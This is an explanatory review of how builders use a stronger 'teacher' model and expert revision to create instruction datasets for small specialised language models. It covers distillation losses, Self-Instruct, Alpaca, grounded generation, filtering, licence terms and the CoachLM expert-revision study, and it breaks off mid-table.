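# Building instruction datasets for small specialised language models with a stronger model and expert revision

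## What instruction datasets are and why specialised fields lack them

An instruction dataset is a collection of examples for training a language model to follow instructions. Each example, called an instruction pair, contains an instruction or question and the answer the model should learn to give. After its initial training on web pages and books, a model can continue almost any text, but it may continue a question with another question. Training on instruction pairs teaches it to answer the question instead.

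Instruction-response pairs are easy to find for general use but not for medicine, law or engineering. Since about 2023, builders of specialised models have therefore had a stronger model write or revise the pairs and have asked experts qualified in the field to correct them or check a sample. They usually use the pairs to train a small language model for one line of work. "Small" in this literature mostly means fewer than ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

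### An instruction pair and the training loss

*How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar, Nazar and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, gives a very short medical pair. The instruction is to answer a closed question about heart medicine, the question is "Is metoprolol a beta-blocker or antiplatelet drug?", and the answer is "Beta-blocker". A much more obscure pair comes from *A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model for engineers who simulate semiconductor devices. The question is what the simulator command "moderesistance" is for, and the answer explains that it makes the program treat metal connections as pure resistors and ignore capacitance and inductance.

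Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on such pairs. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write *x* for the instruction, *y*₁ to *y*_T for the tokens of the given answer, and *θ* for the model's parameters. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

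$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Suppose "Beta-blocker" splits into three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each time with the instruction and the earlier tokens in view. The loss on this pair is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02. If an adjustment of the parameters lifts the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43. Training repeats such adjustments over the whole dataset. (Usage varies: Nazar and colleagues keep "supervised fine-tuning" for continued training on medical text and speak of "instruction fine-tuning" where pairs are involved.)

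The loss measures only the probability the model gives to the answer in the dataset, whether or not that answer is true. If the dataset had given "Antiplatelet drug" as the answer for metoprolol, the same procedure would have pushed the model towards that answer just as firmly. A correct answer in other words earns no credit either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, summarises this as "Imitation copies the answer key." The guide adds that a model trained to imitate can at best become as good as whoever it imitates. That is a sound rule of thumb, though a builder who removes the bad answers first lets the model imitate only the source's better answers.

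In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found that training models of 4 and 7 billion parameters on target answers beyond what they already know makes them more prone to invent facts, even when the answers are true.

### Teacher, student and starting model

The teacher is the stronger model that writes or revises the pairs, and the student is the smaller model that trains on them. Both terms come from knowledge distillation, which *KDFP* (2026) traces to a 2006 technique for compressing a large model into a small one. The starting model is the student before training on the dataset. Any claimed gain must be measured against the starting model, because a comparison with another model of similar size is weak evidence about the data.

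A student can learn from a teacher's text or from its full output probabilities. Learning from text is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher's answer in the place of *y*. In the other method the student tries to match the whole distribution *p*_T that the teacher assigns to the next token, typically by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

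$$\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. The difference matters most where the teacher is unsure. Suppose it gives one diagnosis a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. A student that matches these probabilities also learns the teacher's uncertainty. A dataset with one written answer per question will contain only one of the two diagnoses, perhaps stated with full certainty. *CTPD* (2026) describes this loss of the teacher's confidence and uncertainty as the drawback of working from text.

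Builders mostly train on the teacher's answers because they have no choice. Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities requires the teacher's full distribution and a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) shared by both models. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the strongest teachers usually provide neither. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning on the teacher's answers as the typical method when the teacher is a commercial model accessed through an interface. They trained one student on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat by supervised fine-tuning, and another by a method that rewards answers a second model cannot tell from the teacher's. The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher, but the model that judged the answers gave it lower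 marks.

Most commercial providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). A builder therefore has to read the teacher model's licence as carefully as that of any human-written data.

Fine-tuning does not have to change all of the student's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a layer whose weight matrix *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA* (up to a scaling constant), where *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096. Training then adjusts only the 131,072 numbers in *B* and *A*, less than 1% of the number in *W*. This saves memory, which lets an organisation retrain the model repeatedly on its own hardware. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification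 of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) counts this as an advantage where data must stay on site.

### Why small models, when stronger ones are on sale

A buyer who decides against a large commercial model gives up better reasoning and broader knowledge of the world, as *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) concedes. The paper describes a university policy assistant that runs on a 3-billion-parameter model.

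Confidentiality is the most persuasive reason to accept that loss. Clinical notes routinely contain protected health information, and a hospital needs institutional review, contractual safeguards and regulatory compliance to send them to an outside provider. Closed models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 run only in a vendor's cloud, as *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) notes. Large models with downloadable weights can run on site, but *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) says the hardware they need may be prohibitive for places like dental schools. Small models are the remaining option, though *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) warns that logs, disks and telemetry can still leak data when a model runs locally.

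Control is a less prominent but good argument for running a model locally. A vendor can't change or withdraw a file on an institution's own disk, so the institution can test the model once and know what it is running.

Whether a small model saves money over a commercial one depends on the volume of requests. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) estimates that a hypothetical mid-sized hospital making 648,000 requests a day would pay $900,000 a year at the prices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since superseded. A server would cost $150,000 once, but that figure covers only hardware. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) compares the cost of 10,000 diagnostic cases a year, which is $72 with its small model, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper calls the difference material, but the largest saving is $56 a year, which would hardly pay for an hour of a physician's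 time and would not pay for a dataset. Discounts for text that a commercial model has already processed narrow the gap further in repetitive work.

It is also unclear whether small models respond faster. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* lists quicker responses among the benefits of its very small models, while *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* acknowledges that commercial models respond faster per call than the 7-billion-parameter model it considers.

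On a narrow enough task, a small model may perform nearly as well as a large one. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* reports that tuned models with under a billion parameters rival GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at identifying relations between entities in a text. The commercial models were given no examples or tuning, so the result shows what specialised training can achieve on one task, but not how the large models would perform with the same help.

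*Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (Kumar, Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial case that combines these reasons. Hitachi developed DiagnosticSLM, a 3-billion-parameter model, to help technicians diagnose and repair vehicles. The team ruled out commercial models because of privacy and opacity in regulated settings, and large open models because of the computing power they require. They did all of DiagnosticSLM's training on two consumer graphics cards. They first trained the model on automotive text, then on about 20,000 pairs written by GPT-4o, mixed with the 52,000 general pairs in Alpaca, a public dataset. Finally, they trained it to favour preferred answers over less preferred ones.

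On 876 multiple-choice questions from practice material for mechanics' certification exams, DiagnosticSLM got 45.3% right, compared with 36.5% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model and 25% for guessing. A clearer test of the automotive pairs compares two student models first trained on the same automotive text. The one then trained only on the general pairs scored 37.8%, and the one trained on the mixture of general and automotive pairs scored 44.4%. Adding the 20,000 automotive pairs therefore raised the score by 6.6 points, though some of that gain may have come from the mixture being larger.

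That is a real gain, but the model still gets more than half the questions wrong. Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, did slightly better at 46.9%, and the team did not test GPT-4o on the questions. The case for DiagnosticSLM depends on where it can run. Hitachi was still preparing it for deployment at the time of publication.

### Why the pairs are scarce

Nazar and colleagues estimate that a dataset usually needs at least a few thousand pairs, and often tens of thousands, before fine-tuning shows a benefit. Few organisations can have specialists write that many, because specialists are scarce, their time is expensive, and they have other work. Some of what they know is also hard to write down. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), which compared experts' scores with their stated standards, describes expert judgement as "partly tacit". Kumar and colleagues similarly note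 that mechanics' manuals cover routine operations, but that finding the root cause of a fault takes experience that is rarely written down.

Most of the working records that hospitals and firms produce daily are unavailable as a substitute. Privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union protect patient data, so a dataset builder must at least remove names and addresses and may need the patients' consent. Companies keep the input files that chip engineers write for their simulators strictly confidential because the files reveal details of the manufacturing process. Wang and colleagues could find only one earlier attempt to train a language model on such files, and it used about 7,000 of them.

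The remaining source is published material, which is plentiful but isn't written as requests and replies. A textbook explains a subject in order, and a clinical guideline sets out recommendations. Neither contains a worried patient's question or a junior doctor's incomplete description of a case, followed by a good reply. A person or a model has to invent the request and work out the answer that the document supports.

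Medicine has hundreds of thousands of public question-and-answer pairs, but it lacks enough pairs that resemble doctors' work. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Open Meditron*, gathered eight such datasets containing 216,719 pairs, of which 182,822 came from a single collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Emergency care made up 15% of the material and life-threatening cases under 9%, although doctors may need help most in those situations.

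### From seeds to a tested model

The usual remedy follows a common order, although many projects skip or merge steps.

1. Builders collect seeds: example pairs, guidelines, manuals or case descriptions that give the teacher a starting point.
2. The teacher generates new instructions, answers or both, sometimes with a source text on which the answer must rest.
3. Experts correct the drafts, or a model rewrites existing answers.
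4. Builders check the pairs with automatic filters, and experts read a sample.
5. The student trains on the pairs that survive.
6. Builders test the trained student against the starting model on questions that were not in the dataset.

*Fully Open Meditron*, a project at the Swiss technical university EPFL, carries out nearly the whole process in public. It started from the eight public datasets, 46,469 clinical practice guidelines and a set of case descriptions by clinicians. The teacher model was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Four physicians read three sample pairs for each prompt template and revised the prompts, but not the individual pairs. One change kept treatments that are standard in poorer settings from being excluded as "outdated". Where a question had a known correct answer, the team generated up to eight answers with the teacher, stopping when one matched.

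The finished dataset held 601,519 pairs, of which the teacher produced 384,800. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on all of them took two and a half hours on 16 GPUs, or 40 GPU-hours. Hitachi's fine-tuning on pairs took 47 GPU-hours, after the team had spent some 5,400 GPU-hours having a teacher clean and expand the automotive text. Training the student takes relatively little computing time, but expert attention is much harder to scale. In the Meditron project, it covered three pairs per template.

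## How a stronger model writes the questions and answers

### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, described the procedure from which most later ways of generating instruction pairs descend. It had no separate teacher. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had learned only to continue text, wrote the pairs and then trained on them. The team wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example, and then ran a loop:

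1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and puts them into a prompt that asks for new ones.
2. The model decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a short list of possible answers.
3. For most tasks the model writes an input, such as a text to summarise, and then the answer. For a classification task it picks the answer first and writes an input to match.
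4. Filters remove faulty and repetitive instructions. The rest join the pool, and the loop starts again.

For classification tasks, GPT-3 wrote the answer first and then an input to match it, because writing the inputs first produced examples skewed towards one answer. In a task on spotting grammar errors, for example, the inputs it wrote first were usually sentences without errors.

The test for repetition compares wording. It rejects a new instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to any instruction in the pool is 0.7 or more. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the similarity is

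$$\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

"List the side effects of metformin" and "List the side effects of warfarin" share five of six words, so they score 10/12, or 0.83, and the filter drops the second one although its answer is completely different. "What harm can metformin do?" shares only one word with the first instruction and scores 0.18, so the filter keeps it although it asks for nearly the same thing. This makes the filter crude for specialised fields, where the meaning of an instruction often depends entirely on the name of a drug or a statute. Builders have kept it anyway. *SeRL* (2025), a method for training with little data, uses the same threshold. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) also changes the seeds, replacing some of them during the run with new ones chosen from an analysis of the training logs.

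The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. Training on these examples raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured as ROUGE-L similarity to reference answers. Before this training, GPT-3 mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop. Much of the gain therefore came from learning to answer at all. One author checked 200 of the generated examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were correct. When the team had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite every answer, GPT-3 trained on the new answers did 10% better in human ratings.

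In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had a stronger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, write both the questions and the answers. They started from the same 175 seeds, simplified the loop and generated 52,000 pairs for less than $500. Training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the pairs took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the authors then compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This near-tie is better evidence that Alpaca matched the form of its teacher's answers than that it matched its teacher's knowledge, because the test consisted of everyday requests such as writing emails, and the team reported that Alpaca invented facts more readily. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

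General pairs of this kind do little for a specialised field. *Self-Specialization* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on ten biomedical datasets, where it averaged 43.9 on F1, a score that penalises both missing and wrong answers. The version trained on Alpaca's pairs averaged 46.4. The team also had a different model, with 30 billion parameters, write 5,000 pairs for its own training from 80 biomedical seeds. Its average rose from 30.2 to 48.4. One dataset of yes/no questions inflates this gain, because the model initially scored only 8.8 on it, far below what guessing would score. Without that dataset, the average rose from 32.6 to 43.2, still a much larger gain than the general pairs produced.

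### Expanding a set of specialised seeds

The simplest way to adapt the loop to a specialised field is to change only the seed tasks. For *BioInstruct*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 biomedical seed tasks in about three hours, including summarising patient leaflets and judging whether a patient is eligible for a trial. A program showed GPT-4 three of these tasks at a time and asked it for more. After the usual filtering, the team had 25,005 pairs and used them to train four LLaMA models with LoRA.

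Compared with the starting models, accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions rose by an average of 17.3% in relative terms. On US medical licensing questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 went from 30.4% to 37.3%. On a test of whether one clinical statement follows from another, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 1 did not improve. The largest reported gain, 96%, was for written answers and clinical notes. It is the least trustworthy, because GPT-4 graded models that had learned from its examples to write like it. The starting models had also had no instruction training, and Tran and colleagues did not train one on an equal number of general pairs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning biomedicine and how much from learning to follow instructions.

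The first 5,000 pairs brought most of the improvement. Further pairs helped on questions about research literature but not on the two sets of clinical exam questions. This makes sense if the seeds mainly show GPT-4 what a biomedical task looks like. All the medical facts in the new answers come from what GPT-4 learned in training.

Kim, Jung and Koo (2024), in *Self-Expertise*, tried to correct this in Korean law. Their 980 seeds came from legal experts and cited 560 cases and 916 clauses. Instead of showing whole seeds to the teacher as models to imitate, they took the law out of each answer and built new questions on it:

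1. GPT-3.5-turbo extracts the legal knowledge from an expert's answer, such as the case law behind an argument.
2. GPT-4 acts as an examiner and writes new questions that this knowledge can answer.
3. The team supplies eight handwritten sets of directions for the answer. One asks for a short reply, for instance, and another for the lawyer's sequence of issue, rule, application and conclusion.
4. GPT-4 answers each question eight times, once under each set of directions, with the extracted knowledge in the prompt.

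The result was 19,184 question-answer pairs but only 2,398 different questions, because each question appears with eight answers.

Kim and colleagues made an unusually fair comparison by also running Self-Instruct on the same seeds, with GPT-4 as the teacher, until it had produced 19,000 pairs. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on these pairs, and lawyers scored the answers from 1 to 5.

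| Model | Accuracy, law covered by the seeds | Accuracy, other law | Fluency, other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on Self-Instruct pairs | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| Student trained on the 980 seeds only | 2.07 | 2.88 | 3.22 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.52 | 2.60 | 3.90 |
| Student trained on Self-Expertise pairs | 3.88 | 2.98 | 4.53 |

The 19,000 pairs that Self-Instruct generated from GPT-4's memory left the student less accurate than the 980 expert-written seed pairs alone. Extracting the law before generating pairs raised accuracy a great deal, but mostly on law that the seeds already contained. On other law, the resulting 19,184 pairs raised accuracy by only 0.10 points over the seeds alone, while fluency rose by 1.31. The student wrote fluently about law it did not know but often cited the wrong statutes or precedents, which is worrying in a tool that members of the public may consult.

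### Retrieving a source before answering

Grounding means giving the teacher a source text that its answer must be based on. Kim and colleagues grounded their answers in the information already in the seeds. A search engine or a document collection can supply much more.

In *SearchInstruct*, Barati, Amiri and Faili (2025) built instruction data for Iranian cooking and tourism. People wrote the seed questions, sometimes with a model's help, and aimed for requests that users make but documents rarely contain, such as "My Fesenjan stew turned out too sour. How can I fix the taste?" A model produced variations on these questions and turned each one into a search query. A program then collected documents and removed advertising and other irrelevant text, and the teacher model answered from what remained. Its prompt forbade "information or assumptions outside of this content". The student model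 is trained on the questions and answers without the documents, so it has to learn the facts during training.

The team ran the process three times, each time adding questions in areas where the previous student had done badly, and finished with 8,932 cooking pairs and 7,560 tourism pairs. To test the result, five people who had not written seeds each wrote 20 questions and made a blind comparison between an existing Persian-language model and a version further trained on the new pairs. The new version did better in the areas where the old one had been weak, but it had seen more than 16,000 extra pairs aimed at those areas. The experiment supports the use of targeted data, but it provides little evidence about retrieval, because no student trained on the same questions with ungrounded answers.

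Barati and colleagues also used retrieved news to update a 27-billion-parameter model on political changes. Afterwards the model could name Iran's current president but could not describe his earlier career, which the training data had not covered. To teach a student model a subject, a builder has to cover it from many sides in the training data.

### From a guideline paragraph to a finished pair

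An invented example shows how grounding works and where it fails. Suppose a guideline contains this paragraph, in which eGFR is an estimate of kidney function:

> For women aged 16 and over who are not pregnant and have an uncomplicated lower urinary tract infection, offer nitrofurantoin for three days if eGFR is 45 or higher. Reassess if symptoms do not start to improve within 48 hours.

The builder prompts the teacher to write a question that a family doctor might ask and an answer based on the paragraph. The teacher writes the question "A 34-year-old woman has had burning on urination for two days. She is not pregnant and her eGFR is 80. What should I prescribe?" and the answer "Prescribe nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day for three days. Her kidney function is good enough for it. Send a urine sample for culture, and see her again if she is not improving after 48 hours."

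| Claim in the draft answer | Support in the paragraph |
|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin for three days | Stated |
| Her kidney function is good enough | Follows, because 80 is above 45 |
| See her again without improvement after 48 hours | Stated |
| 100 mg twice a day | None |
| Send a urine sample for culture | None |

The dose and the culture come from the teacher model's training. The dose is right for slow-release capsules but not for ordinary ones, and the answer does not mention this difference. Because the dose is familiar, a doctor reading quickly would probably let it pass.

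A less obvious error is in the question. Burning on urination has several possible causes, but the paragraph applies only once a doctor has diagnosed an uncomplicated infection. Even an answer that copied the paragraph word for word would skip the diagnosis, and checking each claim in the answer against the source would not reveal this.

The builder finishes the pair by putting the diagnosis into the question: "A 34-year-old woman who is not pregnant has an uncomplicated lower urinary tract infection and an eGFR of 80. What should I prescribe, and when should I reassess her?" The answer becomes "Offer nitrofurantoin for three days. Her eGFR is above the minimum of 45. Reassess her if symptoms have not started to improve within 48 hours." If the student model has to give doses, the builder should retrieve a drug reference and regenerate the answer from both texts. The builder should also give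 the teacher model the surrounding paragraphs, because guidelines often list exceptions a few lines further down.

### Covering a field without seeds

Expert seeds leave gaps wherever the experts didn't write one. *DS2-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) uses no seeds and starts from only a description of the task. The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, first lists 50 keywords for the field. In each of 100 rounds it then adds five more basic concepts and five more advanced ones, for a total of up to 1,050 keywords. It also takes further terms from passages in a public text collection.

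The method combines each keyword with the six levels of thinking in Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to plan lessons and exams. The levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. For the keyword "lactic acidosis", a remembering question might ask for a definition, and an applying question might describe a patient. Combining single keywords with the levels gives up to 6,300 combinations, and the stronger model also writes questions that link two keywords.

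To remove bad questions, the teacher answers each one *N* times. For an answer *y*, the share of votes is

$$V(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{ans}(y_m) = \mathrm{ans}(y)\right]$$

where ans(·) picks out the final answer and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If seven of ten attempts end in "metformin", that answer has a share of 0.7. The method discards a question when even its most common answer falls below a set threshold, and otherwise keeps that answer for the dataset. This works well against ambiguous questions and careless slips. A mistake that the teacher makes every time gets a share of 1.0.

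Xu and colleagues trained three student models on 6,000 pairs for each of seven tests in finance, medicine, science, logic and mathematics. They compared the results with the same models before this training and with students trained on the same number of pairs from Self-Instruct, with its seeds adapted to each field.

| Student | Starting model, average score | After Self-Instruct | After DS2-Instruct |
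|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 51.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3% | 23.7% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.7% | 20.3% | 37.8% |

The starting scores of Llama and Mistral were too low to reflect their knowledge, so their very large gains don't reliably show how much they learned from the pairs. Mistral initially scored 4.6% on the multiple-choice finance test, far below what random guessing would give. The starting models were evidently failing to give answers in a usable form. Qwen's gain of 6.0 points is a better measure, and it is 3.2 points more than the gain with Self-Instruct. Qwen also rose from 48.4% to 51.0% on a medical exam but did not improve on graduate-level science questions.

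One author read 500 of the pairs and judged 95% of the answers for the medical exam to be valid. The figure for Self-Instruct was 58%, but its teacher was a far weaker model, and in both cases the reader was a member of the team.

### Elaborating existing text

To build the model for car mechanics described earlier, Kumar and colleagues at Hitachi collected about 700,000 web pages, kept those on automotive subjects, and had Google's Gemma-2-27B rewrite them. They instructed Gemma to delete irrelevant sentences, such as workshop addresses, and to expand the rest with accurate detail from its own "automotive knowledge". The pages set the subject, but Gemma could add claims they did not contain, which Barati and colleagues forbade.

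The student trained on the output, 206 million tokens of continuous text, before training on any instruction pairs. Students trained on the same mixture of pairs scored 44.4% with this stage and 38.2% without it, a gain of 6.2 points. The team did not train a student on the original pages, so it is unknown whether Gemma's additions helped or whether ordinary web text would have done as well. As evidence of quality, the team reports that two thirds of the texts moved closer to descriptions of the main automotive topics, but this only measures whether a text is about cars and would not detect false statements.

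After training on the text alone, the student had not learned to answer questions and chose option C on 868 of the 876 exam questions. Training on a mixture of general and automotive question-and-answer pairs fixed this. GPT-4o wrote only the automotive pairs, working from a topic, one of ten types of task and three examples, without a source text. Automatic checks on its pairs covered subject, length, format and duplication, but not whether the answers were correct.

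### Variety against accuracy

The small model needs varied training questions, because a thousand versions of one question teach it little more than the first. But the further the stronger model moves from an expert's statements or a source document, the more of the content has to come from what it learned in its own training.

Kim and colleagues extracted the legal rule from the experts' answers before asking for new questions. Keeping the rule but dropping the particular case let the teacher invent new situations without inventing new law. The resulting questions were less similar to the originals than questions generated directly from the full answers (0.66 against 0.71). When they increased the number of pairs generated from the same 980 seeds from 19,000 to 30,000, the student's scores fell, which they attribute to overfitting on a narrow stock of knowledge. Adding seeds would probably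 have helped more than generating more pairs per seed.

Filters that raise accuracy can also reduce variety. A vote among the teacher's answers removes bad questions, but also good ones that are hard for the teacher, which the specialised model may need. *SeRL* discards questions on which nearly all answers agree, as well as those on which very few do, to keep the difficulty suitable for learning.

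Filling in the blanks of a template is the easiest way to vary the questions, but also the riskiest. From lists of 30 conditions and 40 drugs, a program can turn the template "How many days should a patient with [condition] take [drug]?" into 1,200 questions. If each drug treats three of the conditions, only 120 of those questions make sense. The other 1,080 have a false premise, as in "How many days should a patient with influenza take amoxicillin?" Influenza is caused by a virus, and amoxicillin is an antibiotic, which has no effect on viruses. A teacher model instructed to answer may well reply "five to seven days", and the student model then learns a wrong treatment and learns to accept false premises.

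None of the usual filters reliably catches this, because the question is fluent, short and different from its neighbours, and the teacher may give the same bad answer ten times out of ten. DS2-Instruct, which links random keywords, runs a milder form of the same risk, as does SearchInstruct, which prompts for variations "by modifying specific details". The SearchInstruct prompt also asks for realistic questions, but asking for them doesn't guarantee them.

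The builder can avoid false premises by taking each combination of values from a real source, such as a table of drugs and their approved uses. Retrieval can also help if the builder discards questions whose premise no document supports. A few false-premise questions are worth keeping, with answers that correct the mistake, because real users often make such mistakes.

### Which teachers a builder may use

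The teacher model's terms of use and the starting model's licence both bind the builder. Taori and colleagues had to rule out commercial use of Alpaca because LLaMA's licence at the time was non-commercial and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models to develop competitors.

In its services agreement, OpenAI still forbids business customers from using output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", apart from a "Permitted Exception". An older version, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), listed two exceptions, one for classifiers that the customer does not distribute and one for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models. A Llama or Qwen model trained on OpenAI's output to write answers fits neither, so its builder has to argue that it does not compete.

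That argument is easy to make for a car mechanic's assistant but harder for a medical or financial one. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, cover products named ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Financial Services, so a company that sells an assistant in either field may well be a competitor. It should get OpenAI's view in writing before generating any pairs. For universities, OpenAI's *Education terms* also ban automatic extraction of output, which is what a script does when it collects thousands of pairs.

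In its service terms, OpenAI promises to protect API customers against claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property. The protection lapses if the customer has modified the output, combined it with other companies' products or had no right to use the input. It therefore appears not to cover a dataset of teacher drafts that experts have corrected and that trains another company's model, or one based on guidelines that the builder had no permission to use.

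Confidential records raise a separate problem, because seeds and source texts are sent to the provider with the prompt. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such contracts, OpenAI's business terms bar it from using customers' content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Even with that restriction, a hospital needs the legal right to send the records. OpenAI's service terms mention a healthcare addendum for patient data in ChatGPT for Healthcare, but a hospital that generates pairs through the API should check that its own contract covers that use.

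Builders with the necessary hardware can run a teacher model with downloadable weights themselves, which avoids sending documents to an outside provider. Kumar and colleagues used a Llama model on their own machines to read Hitachi's internal documents and extract key phrases for web searches, while their prompts for GPT-4o contained only a topic, a task and examples.

A model that can be downloaded may still have licence restrictions, as the first LLaMA did. Before choosing such a model as a teacher, a builder should check that the licence for that exact version allows commercial use and allows training other models on its output. Ready-made datasets need the same check. For example, Kim and colleagues released their legal pairs for non-commercial use only.

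## How experts and models revise the pairs

A teacher model's draft often needs revision before a student model can safely learn from it. A careful doctor can correct a single pair, such as the nitrofurantoin example, without any rules. When several people split thousands of pairs between them, they need a common procedure, or the student will learn from answers written to different standards.

### From a written standard to a second review

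The procedure starts with a written standard that lists the properties every finished pair must have. A standard for clinical pairs might require every dose to appear in the source text and every question to contain the facts its answer depends on. Nazar and colleagues recommend training all raters of a medical dataset on the same guideline, then holding a trial round to measure how much they agree. Revisers need the same preparation. If two doctors correct the same draft in opposite ways, the builder can reword the unclear rule before the doctors revise the other pairs.

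Improving the standard takes expert time as well. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) timed two experts revising written rules for labelling data. On average, editing the rules directly took them 53 minutes, answering questions about the rules took 179, and explaining their labels for individual examples took 169. Two people are too few for a reliable estimate, and their times for direct editing varied widely, at 26 and 80 minutes. Still, it seems sensible to start by having experts edit a draft of the standard.

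The builder then assigns each pair to someone competent to judge it, and sets aside any pair that nobody on the team can judge. The reviser corrects the draft until it meets the standard, and a second person checks the result. Keeping the original draft with the revision is useful because the builder can later use both to train a model to revise. Nazar and colleagues also advise recording which model produced each example.

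### What language experts changed in Alpaca

In *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a Huawei team followed this procedure with 17 language experts, who examined 6,000 pairs drawn at random from Alpaca. The experts were translators, editors and technical writers with an average of 11 years' experience, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the pairs.

Their standard had nine parts and gave the instruction and the answer separate scores out of 100.

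| Part of the standard | Applies to | Requirement | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Answer | No harm to the user or others | A fault limits the score to 40 |
| Correctness | Answer | True, logical, up to date, within the user's constraints | A fault limits the score to 80 |
| Relevance | Answer | Addresses the request | A fault limits the score to 80 |
| Comprehensiveness | Answer | Covers all necessary points | A fault limits the score to 80 |
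| Readability | Both | Clear, correct language and layout | A fault limits the score to 80 |
| Feasibility | Instruction | Unambiguous and possible for a model | A fault limits the score to 80 |
| Contextualisation | Instruction | Includes context, examples or specific requirements | Earns points above 80 |
| Richness | Answer | Varied, detailed, creative | Earns points above 80 |
| Humanisation | Answer | Warm and suited to the user | Earns points above 80 |

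The experts had to keep revising a faulty pair until it scored at least 95. Under this rule, a true, complete and readable answer still needs revision if it lacks warmth and extra detail. The final nitrofurantoin answer, which contains three short sentences from the guideline, would have scored below 95. A reviser would have had to add material and find a source for each new medical claim.

Before revising, the experts set aside 1,088 of the 6,000 pairs. Of these, 41.7% lacked something essential, such as the article to be summarised. Another 27.7%, about 300 pairs, required knowledge the experts lacked, though a music student could answer the published example, which asks for the chords of an E minor scale. The rest contained toxic, copyrighted or otherwise sensitive material (15.9%), would have taken too much rewriting, as with poems (8.2%), or depended on images, audio or video (6.5%).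 Liu and colleagues left the excluded pairs in the training data, so almost none of the questions that most needed a specialist were revised. In a medical or legal dataset, language experts would have to set aside most of the pairs because they lack the specialist knowledge to revise them.

Three units divided the remaining pairs by difficulty. The least experienced unit took tasks with fairly definite answers, such as correcting grammar. Another took questions and advice, and the most experienced took stories and advertising copy. Each unit had an owner who checked the finished revisions. This scheme assigns pairs by writing skill, but a project in a specialised field would divide them by subject.

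The experts revised 2,301 pairs, or 46.8% of those they had not set aside. Liu and colleagues sorted the revised answers by the main change made to each.

| Main change to the answer | Share of revised answers |
|---|---|
| Expanded with further points, explanations or reasoning | 43.7% |
| Rewritten for relevance, fluency or logic | 24.5% |
| Adjusted in layout or tone | 23.3% |
| Corrected for factual or calculation errors | 6.7% |
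| Other changes, including safety | 1.9% |

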